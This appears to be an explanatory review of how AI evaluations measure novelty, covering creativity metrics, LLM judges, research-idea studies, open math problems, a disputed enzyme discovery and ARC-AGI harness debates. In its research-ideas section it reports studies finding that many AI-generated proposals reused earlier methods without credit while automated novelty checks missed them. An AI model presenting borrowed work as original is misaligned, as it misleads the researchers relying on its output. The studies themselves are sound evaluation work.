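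The web collection was too old for a fair test of GPT-4, so Lu and colleagues had three other language models write a new reference set. The index was 30.3% higher for human writing than for GPT-4's. But GPT-4's text should resemble other models' text more closely than human writing does, regardless of its sources. The result shows that GPT-4 writes like other models, but it is little evidence of how much GPT-4 borrows from people.

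Classic novels scored 13.8% higher than books published in 2023. Lu and colleagues attribute this to features such as complex themes and rich language, but old-fashioned wording could also explain the gap. A phrase that was common in Dickens's day may be rare on the modern web, and it would then score as original on the index.

### Distance between meanings

Other metrics compare meanings by using embeddings, the name for lists of numbers that represent content. Evaluators usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The distance between two texts *a* and *b* is then

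distance(*a*, *b*) = 1 − cos(**e**ₐ, **e**_b)

where **e**ₐ and **e**_b are their embeddings. An evaluator can measure the distance from an output to the closest training document, or the average distance between the sentences of a single story. These answer different questions. A story that jumps between unrelated subjects will have a large average distance between its sentences, but this doesn't show that any of them is new to the world.

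The Divergent Association Task, which Olson and colleagues published in 2021 as a creativity test for people, applies the same idea to single words. The test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The scorer discards invalid answers, such as proper nouns, keeps the first seven valid words, and averages the distances between all 21 pairs:

score = 100 × average of (1 − cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ)) over all pairs of words *i* and *j*

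The words "cat", "dog" and "hamster" would keep the score low, while "cat", "treaty" and "gravel" would raise it. People's scores on this task correlate with their scores on older creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a common object.

Nakajima and colleagues gave the task to a range of language models, collecting 500 responses per model at each of up to three randomness settings. They also had a program draw nouns at random from a dictionary database. No family of models beat the random nouns at any setting.

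This is strong evidence against using the task to compare the creativity of models, but the task may still be useful for people. Unlike a random-number generator, people associate words with each other and can't easily pick them at random from a whole dictionary. To get a high score, they have to move away from the associations that come to mind first, which may be why their scores correlate with other creativity tests.

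### Adding an appropriateness gate

Nakajima and colleagues propose a variant, the Conditional Divergent Association Task, in which the nouns must differ from each other but relate to a cue word. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash began its list with "fragmentation", "diversity" and "harmony".

The novelty score is the same as before. Appropriateness is the average similarity between the cue *c* and each of the seven words *w*:

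appropriateness = 100 × average of (1 + cos(**e**_c, **e**_w))

A word with no similarity to the cue contributes 100, and one with a cosine similarity of 0.3 contributes 130. Nakajima and colleagues use a model's novelty score as its creativity score only if its words are significantly more appropriate than random nouns across 539 cues. They don't rank models that fail this test.

Every model passed the gate, so it had no effect on the ranking. Smaller models generally scored higher for novelty, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues describe this as smaller models often showing the most creativity, but the smaller models may have scored higher just because they followed the cue less closely. With hundreds of cues, a model can pass the gate by being only slightly more relevant than a random list, and further relevance doesn't raise its score.

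The researchers acknowledge that the right minimum for appropriateness is an open question, and they recommend reporting a plot of novelty against appropriateness alongside the score. The plot is more informative than the ranking because it shows how much relevance a model's text lost in exchange for variety.

### Comparing stories feature by feature

A single novelty score doesn't show what is new about a text. A story could have an unusual setting and a completely standard plot. *GENIE* (2026) presents a method that scores such features separately. The researchers applied it to long-form stories, as follows:

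1. A language model lists features that matter in creative writing. The researchers settled on six: agent (the characters), perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style.
2. For each writing prompt, a model generates questions about the resulting stories, such as where the action takes place. Another step assigns each question to one feature.
3. A model answers the questions for the story under test and for every story in a reference population.
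4. An LLM judge rates how similar the answers are on a four-point scale, which the researchers convert into a dissimilarity score.

The novelty of story *d* on question *q* is its average dissimilarity from the *M* stories in the population:

*G*(*d*, *q*) = (1/*M*) Σ dissim(answer for *d*, answer for population story *m*)

The novelty of a feature is the average of *G* over all the questions about that feature. If a story scores 0.9 and 0.7 on two questions about setting, and 0.2 on its only question about plot, its novelty is 0.8 for setting and 0.2 for plot. The researchers don't combine the six feature scores into one.

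The researchers tested the method on pairs of stories that differed in one feature and pairs that differed only by paraphrase. Altering a feature changed the scores, but paraphrasing did not change them significantly. A score based on word sequences would usually change in both cases. The LLM judge agreed with human annotators on how similar answers were at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other, though that agreement was only moderate.

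The reference population consisted of 3,404 stories from 21 language models. A high score therefore means that a story differs from what those models tend to write, but human readers could still find the plot clichéd. The researchers discarded incoherent stories before scoring because such stories can get artificially high novelty scores.

### How well n-gram novelty matches expert judgement

Saakyan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of n-gram novelty against expert opinion. They took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 more from summaries of those passages. These models suited the test because their training data is public. Twenty-six professional writers then judged whether short expressions from the passages made sense, fitted the context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if a writer judged that it met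 all three criteria. The study produced 8,618 annotations, including those from a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

About 91% of expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not creative by this standard. That figure is high partly because creative expressions are rare. The writers marked only 7% of all annotated expressions as novel. If 7% of expressions are creative and a metric places every one of them in its top quarter, 72% of that quarter will still be non-creative.

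An increase of one standard deviation in (log) perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative, which would raise a 7% chance to about 13%. N-gram novelty therefore gives some information about creativity, but far too little to identify creative expressions on its own.

It also misses good writing made from ordinary words. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional distance. By contrast, GPT-5's description of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel but didn't fit the context.

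In the text from OLMo and OLMo-2, more novel wording was less likely to fit its context, but this relationship did not appear in the human passages. Training a model to maximise n-gram novelty could therefore make its writing worse, even though skilled human writers can use unusual wording coherently.

### LLM judges and expert preferences

An LLM judge can consider meaning and context, so it might do better than a count of matching words. Saakyan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick out novel expressions and compared its choices with those of the writers. GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding the right expressions with avoiding wrong ones, while random selection scored about 10. It scored only about 14 at finding expressions that didn't fit their context.

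The team then used a separate set of passages in which trained writers and language models had imitated famous authors. Three expert writers had chosen the better passage in each pair. GPT-5's count of novel expressions predicted their choices slightly better than the Creativity Index did. For each one standard deviation increase in the difference between two passages' scores, the odds that an expert preferred the higher-scoring passage were multiplied by 1.88 with GPT-5's count and by 1.66 with the Creativity Index.

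That advantage is small, and when the researchers added the judge's scores to a statistical model that already used the Creativity Index, the improvement was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Also, the experts chose the passage they preferred, and people can prefer a passage for reasons other than novelty.

### A less favourable test in 2026

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) got worse results for both approaches. They collected 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 stories from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Volunteers who didn't know which stories came from a model rated them from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, including novelty, surprise, value and overall creativity.

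Tutone and colleagues compared these ratings with seven automatic metrics. The correlation between the Creativity Index and rated creativity was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in rank order. The index's correlation with each of the other rated dimensions was at most 0.11. Texts that were harder for a language model to predict tended to be rated slightly lower, especially for effectiveness. The highest correlation for any metric was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and how detailed a story seemed.

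Several of the seven metrics measure how varied the words, sentences or grammatical patterns are within a story, without comparing it with earlier work. A weak correlation between these metrics and rated novelty is unsurprising, since a writer can tell a very familiar story in varied sentences.

The LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also scored the stories differently from the volunteers. The volunteers gave the human stories an average of 3.03 for novelty and the AI stories 3.18, a difference that could easily be chance. The judge gave the human stories 4.20 and the AI stories 4.90. It also gave every AI story full marks for overall creativity, so those marks can't be used to tell the AI stories apart. Tutone and colleagues call the judge's preference for AI stories a self-preference bias, but none of the stories came from a Llama model, so the judge seems to have favoured AI writing in general.

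Even among the human stories, the judge's ratings for surprise had almost no correlation with the volunteers' (0.01). The correlation for creativity was 0.23. The judge's creativity scores for those stories averaged 4.90 out of 5, which left little room for a strong correlation.

Some features of the study probably made the automatic metrics look worse than they are:

- **Few ratings per story.** The 115 volunteers provided 441 ratings, or about 2.2 per story. An average of two people's opinions is noisy, and no metric can correlate strongly with noise.
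- **Translation.** About 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. Many of them probably read a translation, while the Creativity Index measured the English wording.
- **Possible copies in the reference set.** The human stories had been online for years. Lu and colleagues removed copies of published texts before scoring them, but Tutone and colleagues describe no such step. A story that was in the reference set would get a very low index however original it was.

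Tutone and colleagues also found no relationship between the index and the ratings when they looked only at the newly written AI stories, so copies can't explain the whole result. The study is good evidence that a high Creativity Index doesn't predict whether ordinary readers will find a story creative. It is weaker evidence about LLM judges, because it used only one, which was older than the GPT-5 judge that Saakyan and colleagues tested.

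The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Saakyan and colleagues asked professional writers about individual expressions, where wording matters most. The volunteers in the 2026 study rated whole stories, and readers may care more about the plot than about whether a phrase has appeared online.

### Detecting copying

A defender of n-gram novelty can reply that these tests apply the wrong standard. Researchers first used the measure to check whether language models copy their training data, and only later to measure creativity. Saakyan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues, which found that GPT-2 sometimes copied large chunks from its training data. For detecting copying, it doesn't matter whether a new sentence is beautiful or even makes sense.

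This reply holds for copying. If a model's output shares a 100-word passage with a document in its training data, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and no literary expert is needed to confirm it. Lu and colleagues also found that the matches in machine-written text come from fewer sources. On average, 13.4 web documents were enough to account for at least half the words in a machine text, compared with 41.2 for a human text. That supports their claim that the models' wording was more derivative, but it doesn't show that the models were less creative in the sense that most theories require, so the name "Creativity Index" overstates what was measured.

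Matching is an imperfect test even for copying. Short matches are often common phrases, like "at the end of the day", and Lu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't prove a model memorised a particular document. A lack of matches proves even less, because commercial models also learn from private data that the evaluator can't search. Exact matching also misses translation. A model could score close to the maximum for novelty by translating a chapter of a Japanese novel that has never appeared in English.

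## How do evaluators judge whether a research idea or result is new?

A research idea isn't new if someone has already published it in different words. Judging novelty therefore means comparing an idea with everything the field already knows, and nobody has read all of that. Evaluators instead ask experts to rate ideas, search the literature for earlier versions, or set problems that have no known solution. Expert ratings of the same ideas have turned out unstable, and a search can prove that an idea is old but not that it is new. Open problems give the firmest evidence that a result is new, though the result may still contain no new idea.

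### Blind ratings by experts

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They paid 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas. Some people did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing the instructions given to a language model to get better results.

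The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200 ideas per topic, which the system ranked in a tournament.

Reviewers might have recognised AI ideas by their style, so all the ideas followed the same template, and a language model then rewrote them in a uniform style. One of the researchers checked by hand that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

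Reviewers rated the ideas for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, giving the human ideas an average of 4.84 and the AI ideas 5.64. A second set of AI ideas, which one of the researchers had picked from the system's output, averaged 5.81. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point.

This is good evidence that reviewers found the AI ideas more novel, but the human ideas were not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared fairly typical human ideas with the top-ranked AI ideas from a large pool.

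Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to find the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 66.0% and 71.9% for papers at two machine learning conferences, where reviewers could see experimental results.

A difference between group averages can be meaningful despite this much disagreement, because random differences between reviewers mostly cancel out over a hundred or more reviews per group. But one idea's score, from two to four reviewers, is weak evidence about that idea. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that reviewers share, such as a tendency to favor impressive terminology.

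Language models did no better as judges. The best one agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time. The reviewing component of the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, agreed with them 43.3% of the time.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ratings held up once researchers carried out the ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or an AI idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

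| Average score (1–10) | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after | 24 AI ideas, before | 24 AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but none of those final differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. So the AI ideas lost their lead, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

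Effectiveness scores fell because some methods that sounded promising didn't work. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since running an experiment can't change whether somebody had the idea before.

Growth in the literature between the two rounds of reviews is unlikely to explain the drop in the AI ideas' novelty score, because it should have lowered the human ideas' score too, and that score hardly moved. Changes by the people running the experiments are also an unlikely explanation. They made about three changes per idea, to details such as sample size or choice of dataset, and left the core methods alone.

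Two other explanations seem more plausible. A finished paper may make it easier to notice that a method resembles an older one. Reviewers may also let their general impression affect every score, so that an ambitious proposal seems more novel and a disappointing result makes the same idea seem less novel. Si and colleagues found that the overall score in the second round correlated highly with all the other scores, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. If that explanation is right, some of the AI ideas' original lead in "novelty" had little to do with how they differed from earlier work.

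### Looking for the original

A reviewer who doubts that an idea is new can look for an earlier version. In 80 of the 298 reviews in the 2024 study, reviewers linked to existing papers to argue that an idea wasn't novel. But they spent only about half an hour on each idea and had no particular reason to suspect copying.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with the 2024 study's system, four sample proposals published with that study, and ten papers by the AI Scientist.

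The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the researchers who wrote the alleged sources and adjusted the score based on their replies.

Those authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The total rises to 18 (36%) if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors. The confirmed cases included two of the 2024 study's four sample proposals. One of them described a "resonance graph" for measuring a model's uncertainty, and its method corresponded part by part to the method in a 2023 paper that used the ordinary term "weighted adjacency matrix".

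The number of documents counted as unoriginal depends on the cutoff score. Another 16 documents scored 3, meaning they had a decent similarity to existing methods but no exact match. Counting those as unoriginal raises the total to 34 of the 50, and only two documents scored 1.

The instruction to presume plagiarism probably made some experts too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. The experts could also have missed sources, since they had limited time.

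A bigger problem for comparisons is that Gupta and Pruthi didn't put any human proposals through the same search. Human researchers also reinvent existing ideas and forget to cite earlier work. The study shows that much AI-written research from 2024 was less original than it looked, but not whether human research was any more original.

### How often automated checks miss a copy

Expert searches are slow, so systems that generate research ideas usually check for novelty automatically. A language model writes search queries, retrieves papers from an academic database, and compares the closest ones with the proposal. In the 2024 study's system, this check discarded only about 1% of proposals. The documents that experts scored 5 had passed through such checks.

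To measure the error rate, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. They then gave two models the copies under three conditions:

| What the model could use | Copies caught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Copies caught by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper side by side | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and the model's own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

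With a literature search, the models missed about a third to a half of the copies. They mostly struggled to find the right paper, since both usually recognised a copy when given the original. GPT-4o had written the copies itself, which may explain its advantage when working from memory.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested 36 of the copies with OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector. Neither tool caught any of them. Turnitin's failure isn't surprising, since it looks mainly for matching text and GPT-4o had reworded everything.

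If 24 of 100 proposals are copies and a checker catches 68.5% of them without rejecting any original ones, it removes about 16 proposals. About 8 of the 84 that pass the novelty check, or roughly one in eleven, are still copies.

Real checkers also mistake original proposals for copies, but this experiment couldn't measure how often because every proposal in the test was a copy. A program that called everything a copy would have scored 100%. The disguised copies were also probably easier to catch than real cases because each came from a single paper.

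These error rates are for models from 2024. Newer models may search better, but there is still reason to test them against people before trusting them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that reviews written by language models concentrate on technical validity and address novelty less than expert reviews do. It also notes that the quality of LLM judges varies a great deal from task to task.

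### Problems with no known solution

Evaluators can also test models on open math problems, meaning problems with no published solution. A model that solves one can't have copied the answer, but it is hard to be sure that a problem really is open.

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in the literature, so GPT-5 had done a useful literature search but had not produced new mathematics. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

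Bloom later helped build a more careful test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that he selected from the 652 Erdős problems still listed as open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed most interesting and difficult. Mathematicians had studied many of them for decades, so an overlooked solution is less likely than it would be for an obscure problem.

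The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and adds no assumptions.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets, which don't count towards the score, brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

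The fixed list and budget matter as much as the scores. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about earlier claims: "Successes are announced and failures are not." If a company announces ten solved problems, outsiders can't tell whether its model tried twelve or twelve thousand. In this evaluation, the number of failures is public.

The 3% may still understate what Astra can do, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. An earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a result the proof relied on.

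Open problems also get solved, and their solutions may then end up in the training data of later models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends, but the test gets smaller each time.

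### A new result without a new idea

One of Astra's five solutions concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had a largest number of about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the largest number can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

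(Astra found this disproof during the official benchmark run, but at a cost of $405, so it doesn't count towards the 3%.)

The computer check confirms that the proof is correct, and the problem's long history makes it very unlikely that someone had already published the result. Neither shows how much of the argument is new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may be enough to solve even a famous problem. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques.

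Although a program can settle whether these proofs are valid, experts still have to judge how many new ideas they contain. Astra disproved another of the conjectures in all six of its attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments. They describe the question of when two proofs are really different as subtle and subjective.

The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, makes expert opinion part of the grading. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but never published the solutions. In its second round, 30 expert referees assessed the correctness, novelty and citations of 39 AI submissions. Evaluators learn more from these reviews than from a pass or fail grade, but referees have to repeat the work for every new system.

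### The enzyme dispute

None of these procedures handles secret or unpublished work well. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI agents had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system has some features similar to those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's gene-editing tools. Its function is still unknown.

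Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes the search as the company reported it. Anthropic's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents searched a huge database of DNA sequences and picked out 3,500 candidates, which the company narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual candidate.

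Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude.

The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian-language summary of the New York Times's reporting, gives more detail on both sides' accounts. Mestre said that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude later analysed. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude and worried that Anthropic had trained later models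 on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Much of what the two sides say is compatible. The finding can be new to the published literature, as Anthropic claims, even if the Copenhagen group already knew it. A literature search couldn't have found Mestre's drafts, and an expert reviewer would have recognised the finding only if they happened to know of his work.

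Credit for a finding depends on whether it was reached independently as well as on who reached it first. If Claude worked only from public data, its rediscovery was independent and would be good evidence of what it can do, though Mestre's group could still claim priority. If Mestre's drafts had reached the model, the evidence would be much weaker, because Claude might have been repeating what he told it. Mestre has raised this as a concern but has not shown that it happened, and Anthropic denies it. The finding's importance is a separate question from priority and independence. Outside scientists interviewed by Scripps News considered the finding preliminary.

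### When a safety decision depends on "novel"

Anthropic also uses the word "novel" when deciding how dangerous its models are. Its safety policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports Anthropic's pre-release tests of the model, associates CB-1 with non-novel weapons and CB-2 with novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

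Anthropic based this judgement largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos in the tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce human expertise.

Under the thresholds Anthropic described for Mythos 5.1, a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of rare experts, whom Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing a new weapon.

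The wording of CB-2 has changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of company policies, an earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised version concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly give such a team substantial help without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

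To apply the threshold for novel weapons, evaluators ask whether the model has the expertise that a new weapon would require. Despite the threshold's name, they don't have to compare the model's output with a reference set. Testing for expertise is a sensible substitute, because nobody should build a weapon to find out whether a design is new and works, but it relies on the assumption that new weapons need rare expertise. That assumption doesn't hold for novelty in general, since some new results on the Erdős problems needed only a small change to a known method.

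The substitute also relies heavily on human judgement. In its outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out that the decision depends on evaluations that take a great deal of human work. Anthropic held that decision "with some uncertainty", and it released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

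## How is performance on unfamiliar tasks tested?

"Novelty" has a third use in AI evaluation, in which the task must be new to the model but the answer can be ordinary. A puzzle with one correct solution can test this well if the model has never encountered a similar puzzle. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). During 2026, the best scores on the newest of them, ARC-AGI-3, rose from under 1% to nearly 100%. Part of that rise came from changes to the software around the models, and it is unclear how much of the rest reflects a general ability to learn.

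### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the tests, explained the reasoning behind them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Researchers at the time mostly compared AI systems with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Chollet objected that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, a chess program can beat every human player without being able to learn draughts.

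Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little prior knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at something new. Suppose two programs start with equally little knowledge of a card game and end up playing it equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. A test of skill would rate them equal, but by his definition the first is far more intelligent.

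Chollet also gave a formal version. Without its weights and averages, the core of the formula for a single task is:

GD / (P + E)

GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system's earlier experience prepared it for. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant information it gained from practice. The full measure averages over a range of tasks. Its quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in data by the length of the shortest program that produces that data. No general procedure can find that shortest program, so nobody can calculate the measure exactly for a real system, and researchers have to use a benchmark instead.

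*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. The tests are worth running even if only this weaker claim is true.

### One grid puzzle

The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. According to *ARCLE* (2024), each puzzle has two to five demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input to produce the whole output grid.

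Here is an invented puzzle in the same style. In the first demonstration, the input has a blue shape of three squares and a green shape of five, and the output has only the green shape. In the second, the input has a green shape of two squares and a red one of six, and the output has only the red shape. The test input has a yellow shape of four squares, a blue one of seven and a purple one of two.

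After the first demonstration, the rule could be "keep the green shape" or "keep the largest shape". The second demonstration rules out the green rule, so the answer is a grid with only the blue shape.

The puzzle requires the concept of an object, some counting and a comparison. Chollet wanted the puzzles to assume only concepts that are innate or nearly so, which keeps P small. The few demonstrations keep E small, and because the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, a solver can't rely on the rule from the last one. The test's organisers also hide some puzzles so developers can't train on them.

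However, the test limits only the experience a solver gets *during* the test. A model trained on a million similar grids gets the same demonstrations as a person who has never seen one, and the score doesn't account for this difference in prior experience.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept this format but made the rules more complex by combining several in one puzzle.

### Games without instructions

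ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with turn-based games. The player chooses an action, sees how the screen changes and chooses again, without ever learning the rules or the objective from anyone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, lists four abilities that the games require:

- **Exploration:** getting information by trying things.
- **Modelling:** using what happened to predict what will happen next.
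- **Goal-setting:** identifying a state worth reaching without instructions.
- **Planning and execution:** finding and following a route to that state.

A game might show a small square, a wall and a ring. When the player presses a button, the square moves, so the player probably controls it. Touching the ring opens a gap in the wall. The player might now guess that the goal is on the other side, and has to plan a route that visits the ring first.

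In the planning tests covered earlier, the prompt gave the model its goal. Here the model has to infer the goal, but calling this "goal-setting" overstates it, because the designer has already chosen the goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, points out that Chollet's definition doesn't specify whether performing tasks on request is enough or whether a system must also set its own goals.

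The score depends on how many actions the player uses. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains in its September 2026 report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the median is 40, a model that takes 80 actions has learned the level less efficiently than a typical successful player.

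ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The two figures are compatible, since a game can be solvable by people even if many of them get stuck or take more steps than necessary.

### How quickly the scores rose

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC-AGI series, reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 mostly stayed below 20% for five years. By 2026, the best models had nearly saturated that benchmark.

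AI systems took less time to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with strict limits on computing. The winning score was 24% in ARC Prize's 2025 results. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the winning score in December 2026 was 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

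Scores fell back to almost zero on ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. OpenAI reports a score of 0.4% for its model GPT-5.5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the December results, gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the second kind.

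### The model or the model with its harness?

OpenAI had started the argument over harnesses in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its engineers found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

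OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize later began reporting results from a "Provider Adapter" harness with similar features.

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
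|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games (OpenAI's test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning it did before each move. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at the maximum setting. On the standard harness, it also scored higher with reasoning set to "none" (35.2%) than to "low" (17.5%). This may be because, with private reasoning switched off, the model put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

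ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so a test that removes that reasoning is a poor measure of the product people use.

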